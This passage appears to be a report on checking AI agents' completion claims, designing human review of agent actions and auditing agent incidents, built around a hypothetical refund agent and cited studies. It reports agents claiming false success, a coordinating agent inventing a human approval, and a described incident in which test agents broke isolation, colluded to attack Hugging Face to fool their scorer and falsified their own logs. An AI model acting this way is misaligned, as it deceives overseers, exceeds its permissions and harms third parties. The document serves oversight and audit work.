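Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of claim.

In one report, an agent wrote that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button instead, but asking the plain question did not reveal the difference. In another case, FaithDetector raised a false alarm because nobody had confirmed that an installation command created a file it normally creates.

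The program's developers produced the scores and labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. The test left out claims that the record could not settle, so it doesn't show how FaithDetector would handle the claim that C-022 has received a refund.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Advani concluded that language-model judges are poor monitors, but Yang and colleagues found that a language model could check reports well. Their scores are not comparable because one study used AUROC and the other used F1. The studies also differ in three other ways.

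Advani's judges assessed whether the whole task had succeeded, while FaithDetector checked whether the record supported each claim. An agent that corrected the wrong customer's order and reported exactly what it had done would have failed the task but written a faithful report.

The models were also from different generations. Advani's judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, while FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra. Even when given only the plain question, GPT-6 Astra found about 60% of the unfaithful claims.

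The third difference is the evidence available. Advani's judges read a transcript but could not query the database that determined the correct answer. FaithDetector could search the same records the annotators had used, and its test included only claims that those records could confirm or refute.

No study has varied all three, but other studies suggest that the question and the evidence both matter. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, whether an agent's final report was faithful to its work. Given the agent's files and varying amounts of the transcript, the models scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the measure Advani used.

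In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested whether a small language model could detect faults in an agent's work at a simulated refund desk, varying the model's evidence and instructions separately. The test included 200 runs with a fault that left the agent's reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. When the model saw only the request and the reply, it could not tell these runs from correct ones. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged 138 of the faulty runs.

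Even the judge with the best instructions rarely checked the reply. Mohammadi added an invented statement, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription, to some replies. The judge always caught one of the four statements, an apology that promised a voucher, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Splitting the report into claims is therefore much better than giving a general instruction to review the run.

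Access to more evidence doesn't guarantee that a checker will use it well. In the comparison by Sanayei and colleagues, a checker that read only the agent's response had an F1 score of 0.65 for finding unmet requirements. Their own program, which used the same model and searched the log and the final state, scored 0.96. But another program with access to both the log and the final state scored only 0.52.

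### Comparing the ways to check a completion claim

Checking the end state is usually the most reliable method when a program can read the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two checkers with people on 120 computer tasks. A program that read the exact state of the application matched people's verdicts on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge matched them on 95. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judges were right in 88% to 95% of runs on three sets of phone tasks. Some errors came from changes that the screen didn't show, such as a deletion from a database.

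Giving the judge tools to inspect the system narrows the gap. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised F1 by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. Sun and colleagues tested their judge on 36 programming tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. It picked a successful run in 30 of them, while a judge that used the same model but read only transcripts did so in 24. Two of the six misses by Sun and colleagues' judge came from reading a requirement too literally. In two others, it accepted a failing run because it relied on material the agent had left behind.

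| Method | What it reads | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | The affected system | Agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks in *OpenComputer* | Someone has to write it for each kind of task |
| Simple classifier | Words or calls in the log | AUROC of 0.83 in Advani's test | Learns patterns that accompany false claims, and needs local examples |
| Judge with a transcript | The log and final message | AUROC of at most 0.65 in Advani's test | Trusts confident wording |
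| Claim checker that can search | The log and sometimes the system | Macro-F1 of 93% for Yang and colleagues; F1 of 0.96 for Sanayei and colleagues | Takes more time and money, and can misread a requirement |

The checks differ widely in speed and cost. Advani's classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. Sanayei and colleagues spent $297.69 checking 100 runs, or about $3 each. A ledger query costs almost nothing, but someone must first define what it should find.

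An end-state check is only as good as that definition. Sun and colleagues found a program that had passed a benchmark's tests despite a mathematical fault, because the tests repeated the same few inputs. Their system tried 4,083 inputs and found one that made the program fail. An end-state check also can't show whether Marsh approved the $260 refund, because the ledger doesn't record approvals.

Xu and colleagues tested another option, a classifier that reads the numerical values inside the agent's model while the agent works. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, better than the judges in the same test. The agents ran on small open models, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which customers of proprietary models don't have.

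### How many "complete" labels are wrong

The failure rate and the rate of false success together determine how far a "complete" label can be trusted. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 runs, of which 200 fail, and the agents report 45% of those failures as successes, as in Advani's airline tasks:

> False "complete" labels: 200 × 45% = 90
>
> All "complete" labels: 800 + 90 = 890
>
> Share that is wrong: 90 ÷ 890 = 10%

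The agents misreport almost half of their failures, but a person who trusts the label will be wrong about only one run in ten, because most runs succeed.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Share reported as success | Wrong "complete" labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 45 of 945 | 5% |
| 200 | 45% | 90 of 890 | 10% |
| 400 | 45% | 180 of 780 | 23% |
| 200 | 3%, as in telecom | 6 of 806 | 0.7% |

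The calculation assumes that the agents report every successful run as complete, and that a failed run is labelled complete only if the agent claims success. It also assumes that the benchmark's rate applies to the company's agents, which may be badly wrong because rates vary widely between models. It treats each run as either a success or a failure, so Marsh's run counts as one failure although 37 customers got their money.

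The company can replace the borrowed rate with its own by checking the end state of a random sample of runs. If it checks 100 of the 890 runs labeled "complete", it should find about 10 wrong labels. Finding 10 would put the true share of wrong labels between about 6% and 17%, or roughly 50 to 150 of the 890 runs. With 400 checks and 40 errors, the range would narrow to about 8% to 12%. If a sample of 100 had no errors, the true share could still be about 3%.

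The sample has to be random, because checking only the runs that customers complain about would show which complaints are justified but not how many false successes nobody has noticed. A sample of 100 would still miss about 80 of the 90 errors. For refunds, the company can run the ledger query on all 890, so sampling makes more sense when a person has to do each check.

In that case, a classifier can help choose which runs to check. If it performed as well as in Advani's test, it would flag about 65 of the 90 false successes and 43 of the 800 true ones. Checking those 108 runs would find about 65 errors, compared with about 11 in a random sample of the same size. The company would still need to check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the classifier missed.

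Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of runs had faults, almost half of the judge's alarms would be false.

### Claims that resist checking

Causal explanations are hard to check because a log records what happened in one run, while a causal claim also depends on what would have happened otherwise. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent blamed an app's lack of sound on one component. A later test bypassed that component together with others, so it could not show which was at fault. If the refund agent blamed the timeouts on an overloaded payment service, even the service's own load records might show only that the overload and the timeouts happened together. The claim should stay undecidable until someone tests the cause separately.

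Statements about quality, such as "I wrote a clear and sincere apology", can't be checked against an end state. Any verdict on them is an opinion, and the record should include who gave it.

Claims that something does not exist can be checked in principle, but doing so often takes a lot of work. Confirming "No other customer was overcharged", for example, would require comparing every invoice with the correct price, although a single counterexample would disprove it.

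Predictions and promises can't be checked until later. If the agent writes that the overcharge will not happen again, the most useful entry beside the claim is the date of the next billing run and the name of the person who will check it.

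## Deciding who reports what and what people review

A useful status update combines facts from the log with statements that only the agent or the owner can supply. The table assigns each kind of statement to the reporter with the best access to the relevant information, and gives the best argument for choosing a different reporter.

| Statement | Reporter | Reason | Best case for another reporter |
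|---|---|---|---|
| Started, waiting or ended | Software | Events establish it, and one rule covers every session | Helen Marsh may know that a waiting session no longer matters |
| Tests run, calls made and their results | Software | The log already has the results, and retelling them can add errors | The agent can explain that it expected a test to fail |
| Cost | Software | The harness counts the model's usage | A person can add staff time, which the harness doesn't record |
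| What the agent tried | Agent | A log lists calls without explaining which ones served the same goal | A plain list of calls can't contain a false summary |
| What the agent left undone | Agent | Some unfinished work appears on no list | A program that compares the ledger with Marsh's list can't forget a customer |
| Where the agent is unsure | Agent | No event records doubt about the instructions | A separate model may judge the work more critically |
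| Priority | Owner | It depends on facts outside the session | A rule can sort by amount at once, even at night |
| Acceptance | Owner | Somebody has to answer for the result | A ledger query is more accurate than a person's reading |
| Decision to bear a risk | Owner | It commits the company's money or reputation | A written rule treats small risks consistently |

The company should use both sources to find work left undone. The ledger comparison finds any customer on the list who has no refund, and the agent may notice that the list is missing customers.

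Each of the agent's claims should include a link to a logged event or a ledger entry. Software can then confirm that a linked event, such as e131, exists and label any claim without a link "no evidence given". Marsh doesn't have to search for a linked event, but the agent can still misdescribe it, so the claim must still be checked against the record.

### Fully automatic updates and fully manual sign-off

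Fully automatic updates take nobody's time and don't depend on anyone's honesty, so they may well be the better choice for large numbers of routine sessions. But they leave out any warning that isn't recorded in an event. One compromise is to keep the agent's report but show it below the counts.

Under fully manual sign-off, a person approves every action. Each decision can then be traced to someone, and that person may know things the agent doesn't, such as whether a customer has already received a cheque. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

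| Who decided | Requests per person | Share of the seven extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model for eight routine actions, the person for the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules that the person wrote beforehand | 10.9 | About 40% |

Asking people to approve every action gave the best protection, but they still allowed four in ten of the extra actions. The standing rules did worst because participants mostly chose "ask me" (114 of 140 rules) and then said yes when asked. Participants approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group. No real money was at stake, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

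The second row is the most useful for designing a review process, because a filter removed almost half of the requests while blocking fell only slightly. But this filter happened to pass all seven extra actions to the person, and a filter in real use would miss some.

### How closely people read what they approve

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. This doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a survey of 107 software practitioners. Asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. People probably overstate their care in such surveys.

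Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so people who check finished work carefully may still approve the actions that produced it without close review. Only 20% of the developers surveyed log or audit the agent's actions. Those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), so warning staff about the risks may not be enough.

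A controlled test described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) gave a worse result. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the reviewer, and paid testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at risk, but neither point easily explains such a large gap.

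In an earlier test, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic says the reviewer should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Reviewers may also approve work more readily as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. The researchers suspect habit, but they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved, which would justify both changes.

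Unclear requests also make human review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do to their files. A request to Marsh should therefore read "Pay $260 to C-017, who was overcharged $260", rather than just name the payment tool.

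### Anthropic's evidence on agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of people who stop approving each step. It analyses millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, including sessions with its coding agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in. It concludes that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

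The data fit this interpretation, but more interruptions don't prove that people interrupt at the right time. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more correction. The strategy suits programming better than payments, because a developer can usually reverse a bad edit, while stopping the agent doesn't recover money it has already sent.

Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible. A company shouldn't apply that average to its own agents without checking what they do. At least 37 of the refund agent's 40 calls sent money that the company could recover only by asking for it back.

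### Whether people find errors when they look

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 tasks that contained one (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

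These reviewers did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they often chose the wrong extra check, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A test with an approved charge and an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the total should have been zero.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference includes time spent on the repair, so it doesn't show that they would have found the missed faults with five more minutes of reading.

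Better displays have helped less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how users check an agent that browses the web. In the first, users saw the agent's ordinary step-by-step trace. When the task was to compare ticket prices at an aquarium, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find, and only three of the users noticed.

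The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative.

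The third study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace, with links between them, and compared this with the trace alone.

| | Trace alone | Trace with linked list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The list made people faster and more confident but barely more accurate. It showed a green tick whenever the agent wrote in its trace that it had met a requirement, even if this was false. A status update can avoid this by basing its ticks on the ledger and showing the agent's claims as plain text. The list of assumptions is worth copying, because participants liked it and some used it to find errors.

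### Matching the report to the stakes

The amount of reporting and review should depend on how much damage an error could do and how easily someone could undo it.

| | Documentation edit | Refund task | Production database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | A reader follows a wrong instruction | A customer gets no money, or gets it twice | Thousands of records disappear or become wrong |
| How to undo it | Restore the old text | Ask the customer to return the money | Restore a backup and lose later entries |
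| Before the agent acts | No approval | A person approves refunds above $200 | Two people approve the exact command after a trial on a copy |
| Agent's report | One line, with a link to the edit | What it tried, left undone and is unsure of | The same, plus a plan for undoing the change, written before it starts |
| Software's check | Spelling and broken links | All 40 customers in the ledger | Record counts and running services, straight after the change |
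| What people read | A random sample | Exceptions and a random sample | Every session |
| Owner's decision | Accepts edits as a group | Accepts the run after the ledger check | Accepts the risk beforehand and the result afterwards |

Fully automatic updates are therefore reasonable for documentation edits, while database changes should require manual sign-off. The refund task needs a mixture of the two. The strictest column is not excessive, because Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases where an agent tried to change the structure of a production database on its own initiative.

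The labels at the top of the table are only a first guess. An edit to the dosage instructions for a medicine, for example, belongs with the database change. An agent could also stay within the limit on each action and still issue 4,000 refunds of $40, spending $160,000 without requesting approval, so the company should also limit the total for each run.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they already look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But for most types of action, developers on safety-critical systems told Wu and colleagues that they approved without close review more often than other developers did. Differences between developers also accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. The company should therefore set the levels itself,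 as Wu and colleagues recommend, and not leave them to each employee's habits.

### Reviewing 30 sessions a day

Suppose Marsh's department runs 30 agent sessions a day and a careful reading takes 12 minutes:

> 30 sessions × 12 minutes = 360 minutes, or 6 hours

That leaves two hours of an eight-hour day for correcting errors and everything else. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line reading cannot keep up with the code their agents write.

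The alternative is to let software choose most of what people read by flagging exceptions. An exception is a session with a failed or refused call, an unanswered request, a mismatch with the ledger, or a final message that doesn't match the counts. The refund run meets several of these conditions. Suppose six of the 30 sessions are exceptions, and four of those contain a real error. Three of the other 24 contain a silent error, one that triggers no rule. If reviewers find every error in the exceptions and 39% of the silent ones they read, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the three methods compare as follows.

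| Method | Time per day | Errors in the sessions read | Errors found, on average | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 6 hours | 7 of 7 | 5.2 | Silent errors that the reader overlooks |
| Read exceptions | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 of 7 | 4 | Every silent error |
| Read exceptions and 4 random others | 2 hours | 4.5 of 7, on average | 4.2 | Most silent errors |

Reading everything takes almost five hours more than reading only the exceptions and finds about one more error a day. The extra time is worth it for database changes but not for documentation edits. The 39% is only a placeholder, since the rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks in the study.

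If people read only the exceptions, they would miss three errors and, worse, nobody would learn that those errors exist. An incomplete customer list, for example, triggers no rule, so the same omission could recur every day without anyone reading a session that showed it.

The random sample is weak against single errors. On 56% of days, it would contain none of the three sessions with a silent error. It is much better at revealing faults that recur. If one kind of fault affects one of the 24 unflagged sessions each day, the chance that at least one case enters the sample within 20 working days is:

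> 1 − (20 ÷ 24)²⁰ = 97%

But if the reviewer recognises the fault only 39% of the time, the chance of finding it falls to about 74%. The company should therefore spend longer on the sampled sessions than on the exceptions, where the software has already flagged the problem. Allowing 24 minutes for each sampled session would bring the day's total to 2 hours 48 minutes. Software should also choose the sample after the sessions end, so that reviewers can't pick the short ones.

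The order of reading may matter too. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between them. The second figure comes from six people, so this is weak evidence, but mixing the sampled sessions in among the exceptions adds no work.

Reviewers also need to learn what they missed. The same participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the gain. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a type of agent failure considered it easier to notice than people who had not. A company could occasionally add an old session with a known error to the sample, both to give reviewers that experience and to measure how many errors they find.

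### A complete status update for the refund run

The update below follows the allocation table and assumes the company requires the agent to state what it tried, what it left undone and what it is unsure of. The cost, the ledger check and Marsh's decisions are invented.

| Line | Reporter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Session: ended at 10:46:48 | Software | Last status event |
| Calls: 40 refunds attempted, of which 37 succeeded, 2 timed out and 1 was refused | Software | Count of call results |
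| Cost: $1.20 of model usage | Software | Harness usage record |
| Result: incomplete, with 37 of 40 refunds in the ledger at 10:55 | Software | Ledger query against Marsh's list |
| Tried: "I attempted each refund once and did not retry the two timeouts." | Agent | 40 calls with no repeats; e131, e133 |
| Left undone: "I did not issue the $450 refund to C-031, because nobody approved it." | Agent | e152 |
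| Unsure: "I don't know whether C-022 ($38.50) and C-023 ($41.00) have been paid." | Agent | Timeouts at e131 and e133 |
| Priority: C-031 comes first | Marsh | Her entry at 11:05 |
| Acceptance: not accepted until the ledger shows all 40 refunds | Marsh | Her entry at 11:05 |
| Risk: nobody resends the two small refunds before a second ledger check at 15:00, even though those customers may wait longer | Marsh | Her entry at 11:05 |
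| Next step: "I'll sort out all three by Thursday." | Marsh | Her commitment, which nobody can check until Thursday |

The agent's original message, "I have issued all 40 refunds", gave no evidence and didn't identify any decisions for Marsh to make. In the new update, she can see which three customers need attention and open the relevant event for each.

The agent could fill in its three required lines dishonestly. But if it wrote "Left undone: nothing", the line would appear just below a ledger result of 37 out of 40, and Marsh would see the contradiction without opening the log. The mismatch would put the session among the exceptions even if she were away. Her part of the update is four short lines, which she can write in a minute or two because the software has already done the counting.

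## Reconstructing an incident and assigning responsibility

Some errors get past even a good review process, and somebody then has to work out from the records what happened. Suppose the refund run had gone differently. Helen Marsh gives her list of 40 customers to a coordinating agent, which hands customer C-031 to a refund agent, and the $450 refund goes out although nobody approved it. An auditor notices the payment two weeks later and investigates in six steps:

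1. Preserve the records.
2. Fix the time window.
3. Build one timeline from several sources.
4. Test each action against the rules in force at the time.
5. Trace the delegation chain.
6. State what the records cannot establish.

The auditor should preserve the evidence first. The company's retention plan keeps reasoning traces for 30 days, so she has 16 days left to suspend their deletion. She should copy the sessions of both agents, the payment ledger and the history of the permission settings, and record a fingerprint of each copy. Asking the refund agent what happened would not help. Kainan and Hershman point out that once a session ends, there is no colleague left to question. A new session of the same model would have to read the log like anyone else, and might invent a plausible explanation.

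The time window should start before the run, because a rule or setting can change before the agent's first action. Here, a window starting at 10:00, with Marsh's instruction, would leave out the most important event of the morning.

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:41:10 | Settings history | An account called ops-2 raises the harness's approval limit from $200 to $500 |
| 10:00:05 | Coordinating agent's session | Marsh asks for the 40 refunds |
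| 10:13:50 | Coordinating agent's session | The coordinating agent writes to the refund agent: "Refund C-031 $450. Helen has approved this." |
| 10:14:20 | Refund agent's session | The refund agent requests the payment and the harness allows it |
| 10:14:21 | Payment ledger, corrected | C-031 receives $450 |
| 10:14:22 | Refund agent's session | Result: succeeded |

The ledger needed correcting because it originally recorded the payment at 10:10:21, four minutes before the agent requested it. The other refunds also appear about four minutes too early, so the ledger's clock was probably slow. Without that comparison, the auditor might have suspected that somebody had paid C-031 by another route.

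In the fourth step, the auditor applies two rules, the company's written policy and the limit set in the harness. The policy requires a person's approval above $200, and the log contains none for this payment. The same log does contain Marsh's approval of the $260 refund, so the missing entry is evidence that nobody approved the payment. The payment was within the harness's $500 limit, so an auditor who checked only that setting would miss the policy violation.

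The delegation chain runs from Marsh through the coordinating agent and the refund agent to the payment tool and the service behind it. The ops-2 account is not in the chain because it took no part in the run, so the auditor has to trace the setting separately to the person who used that account and whoever asked for the change.

Her finding might read:

> The refund agent paid $450 to C-031 at 10:14 without the approval that company policy requires. The harness allowed the payment because someone using ops-2 had raised the limit to $500. The coordinating agent had wrongly told the refund agent that Helen Marsh had approved it. I could not establish who used ops-2, or why the coordinating agent wrote that she had approved it. The company did owe C-031 the money.

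The last two sentences are as important as the rest. Marsh had approved the $260 refund four minutes before the false message, so the coordinating agent may have treated that approval as covering C-031. This remains a theory even if a reasoning trace supports it. Since the customer got the right amount, the control failed but caused no loss, which should affect how the company responds.

### How the finding depends on the log

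The auditor could write that finding only because the log contained the coordinating agent's message and the settings history. A log with different contents would lead the auditor to different conclusions about the same $450 payment.

| Coordinating agent's message | Limit was $200 | Limit was $500 |
|---|---|---|
| "Get approval above $200" | The harness failed to enforce its limit, or the call bypassed it; the refund agent also ignored an instruction | The refund agent ignored an instruction, and the setting let it |
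| "Helen has approved this" | The harness failed or the call bypassed it; the coordinating agent also passed on a false statement | The coordinating agent misled the refund agent, and the setting let the payment through |
| Not in the log | The harness failed or the call bypassed it; no finding about either agent | The setting was wrong; no finding about either agent |

If the log lacks the limit as well, the auditor can tell only that the refund agent made a payment that needed approval and had none. The refund agent then looks solely responsible, because it is the only part of the system she can see. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem in a case where one agent delegates to another, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. A log of the final call shows which agent made it, but not which agent started the task or the choice of add-on.

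The owner field affects who is held responsible, though it doesn't change the explanation of the incident. If Marsh is listed as the owner of the run and a named engineer as the owner of the permission settings, each can be asked about their own part. If only Marsh is listed, her manager may hold her responsible for a limit she had never heard of.

### Cause and blame

The log supports the claim that the changed limit was a cause of the refund. If the limit had still been $200, a working harness would have stopped the refund whatever the coordinating agent wrote. The claim that the agent's inaccurate message was a cause is weaker, because the refund agent might have paid even if the message had been accurate. The company could rerun the task 50 times with an accurate message and count the unapproved payments. This would estimate how often the refund agent pays without approval, but not establish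 whether it would have done so that morning.

Neither claim settles who is to blame. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they knew or should have known what might follow and could have acted differently. The log entry for ops-2 would be the same whether an engineer raised the limit carelessly, followed a manager's order or was testing what he believed was a copy of the system. Under a law or contract, a company can be legally responsible for a loss even when nobody there behaved badly. To settle these questions, the auditor would need emails, job descriptions and contracts, which the activity log doesn't contain.

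Nian and colleagues' audit verdict identifies a responsible component or chain of components, so an engineer knows what to repair. It doesn't identify who should apologise or pay, because a component can't do either. People disagree about whether an AI model could ever deserve blame, but a company that blames its refund agent still hasn't identified anyone who can apologise or pay.

Accident investigators in other fields have long looked beyond the last action. Ezell and colleagues use an aviation scheme that sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, poor supervision and the organisation's own practices. In the refund case, the unsafe act was the payment, and the condition that preceded it was the false message. Supervision failed when nobody noticed the new limit, and the organisation had let several people share one account. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's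 error as the cause closest to the harm, but one that arises from the system's design and its circumstances. An investigation that examines only the refund agent's error would therefore miss most of what the company can fix.

### Competing claims about who should answer

Suppose now that the company had not owed C-031 anything and can't get the $450 back. Four parties could point at one another.

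| Party | Case for holding it responsible | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| User: Marsh | She started the run and owns its result | She didn't know about the new limit, and the harness never asked her |
| Deploying organisation: her company | It chose the tools and the limits, and decided who could change them | It may have followed the harness maker's instructions |
| Harness maker | Its product let one account raise a payment limit without a second person or a warning | It may have offered a stricter option that the company turned off |
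| Model developer | Its model claimed an approval that did not exist | It doesn't set the company's limits, and may have warned that the model makes such errors |

Kainan and Hershman assign most of the responsibility to the organisation that operates the agent. They argue that a model provider can train a model towards safer behaviour but doesn't choose the tools, credentials or checks in a customer's system. They apply this to the Hugging Face break-in, where they say isolation and tool access were properties of the harness and not of the model. The argument is sound but incomplete. Their employer, JFrog, also sells software for such checks and makes Artifactory, the package store through which the agents in that incident exchanged messages. JFrog might well prefer an account that holds whoever set up the software responsible.

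A customer can also fairly reply that it can't inspect or retrain the model. If the developer knew that the model invented approvals in one run out of 20, a warning in the small print would be a weak defence. Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and say none of them can make agents reliable alone. That is a fair description of who can reduce the risk, but it becomes an evasion if every party uses it to pass the complaint to another.

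The strongest claim is against Marsh's company, because it controlled the limit that would have stopped the payment. The company could then try to recover the money from a supplier if the evidence showed a defect. If the limit had been $200 and the harness had ignored it, the claim against the harness maker would be much stronger. The settings history therefore matters more to this dispute than the refund calls, although the law and the contracts would still decide who pays.

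### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much harder the six steps become with many agents. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

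Their two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The board's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts contained the agents' actions and full reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

During a security repair on 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that carried the agents' earlier messages, which erased them. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so they could have changed entries. METR considers it unlikely that they did, because the attempts it saw had failed, but can't rule it out.

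OpenAI set the time window, from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded both the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR could therefore describe this incident but could not determine whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI retrieved.

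METR also tested whether it had the right transcripts by taking messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the likely writer of six more. Any auditor can use this test. In the refund case, the auditor would pick refunds from the ledger and check that each has a call in the log.

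### Using agents to read the logs of agents

Three people couldn't read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages. METR spot-checked what it could and says it had to defer substantially to the agents.

Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

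GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents that participated in the incident. METR found no case of the analysis agents lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. An investigator who has to use a model for this work could at least repeat a sample of the analysis with another developer's model, which would make shared errors less likely.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of their own tool calls. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find. A signature applied afterwards would have protected the false entries along with the true ones. The incident is a strong reason to compare a harness's log with records that the agent can't reach.

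### What METR concluded about motive

METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although their actions alone suggest that they were trying to steal the answers. Many had decided that their tasks were impossible, and they were often right. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into by the permitted method.

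METR's analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

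About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate. The labels are also based on reasoning traces. The broad conclusion that most wanted to understand the scorer is better supported than the percentages, because the agents' messages to each other were also largely about the scorer.

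The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had got each answer, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

### Responsibility in the Hugging Face case

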